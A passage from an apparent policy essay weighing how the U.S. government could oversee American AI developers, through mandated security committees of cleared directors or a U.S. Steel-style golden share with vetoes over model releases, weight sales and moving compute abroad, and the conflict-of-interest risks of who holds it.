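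A more ambitious option would be to adapt the tools of foreign ownership law for developers with American owners. Congress could require any company that builds very powerful models to have a permanent security committee of cleared directors. The government could also make such a committee a condition of a large contract. Without a new law or the developer's consent, DCSA and CFIUS could not impose one on a company that had no foreign interest.

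Cleared directors might have helped in June, because officials could have shown them classified evidence about the threat and the directors could have pressed management for a fix before Commerce acted. They would have been less useful in February, when the two sides understood each other but disagreed. The directors would have either supported Anthropic's bans or become the government's means of lifting them.

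A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would give officials more direct power. At an AI developer, it could let them veto the release of a model, the sale of its weights or the transfer of its main computing clusters abroad. CFIUS could ask for such a share as part of a foreign takeover, but it would struggle to justify one over a Gulf fund's small passive stake. A veto would also be a poor way to make a developer accept military work, because blocking a company's decisions does not oblige it to sign a contract.

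Who holds the golden share would matter as much as which vetoes it carries. If an AI developer partly owned by MGX gave its vetoes to Trump personally, as U.S. Steel did, a president whose family did business with MGX's chairman could veto the developer's decisions.
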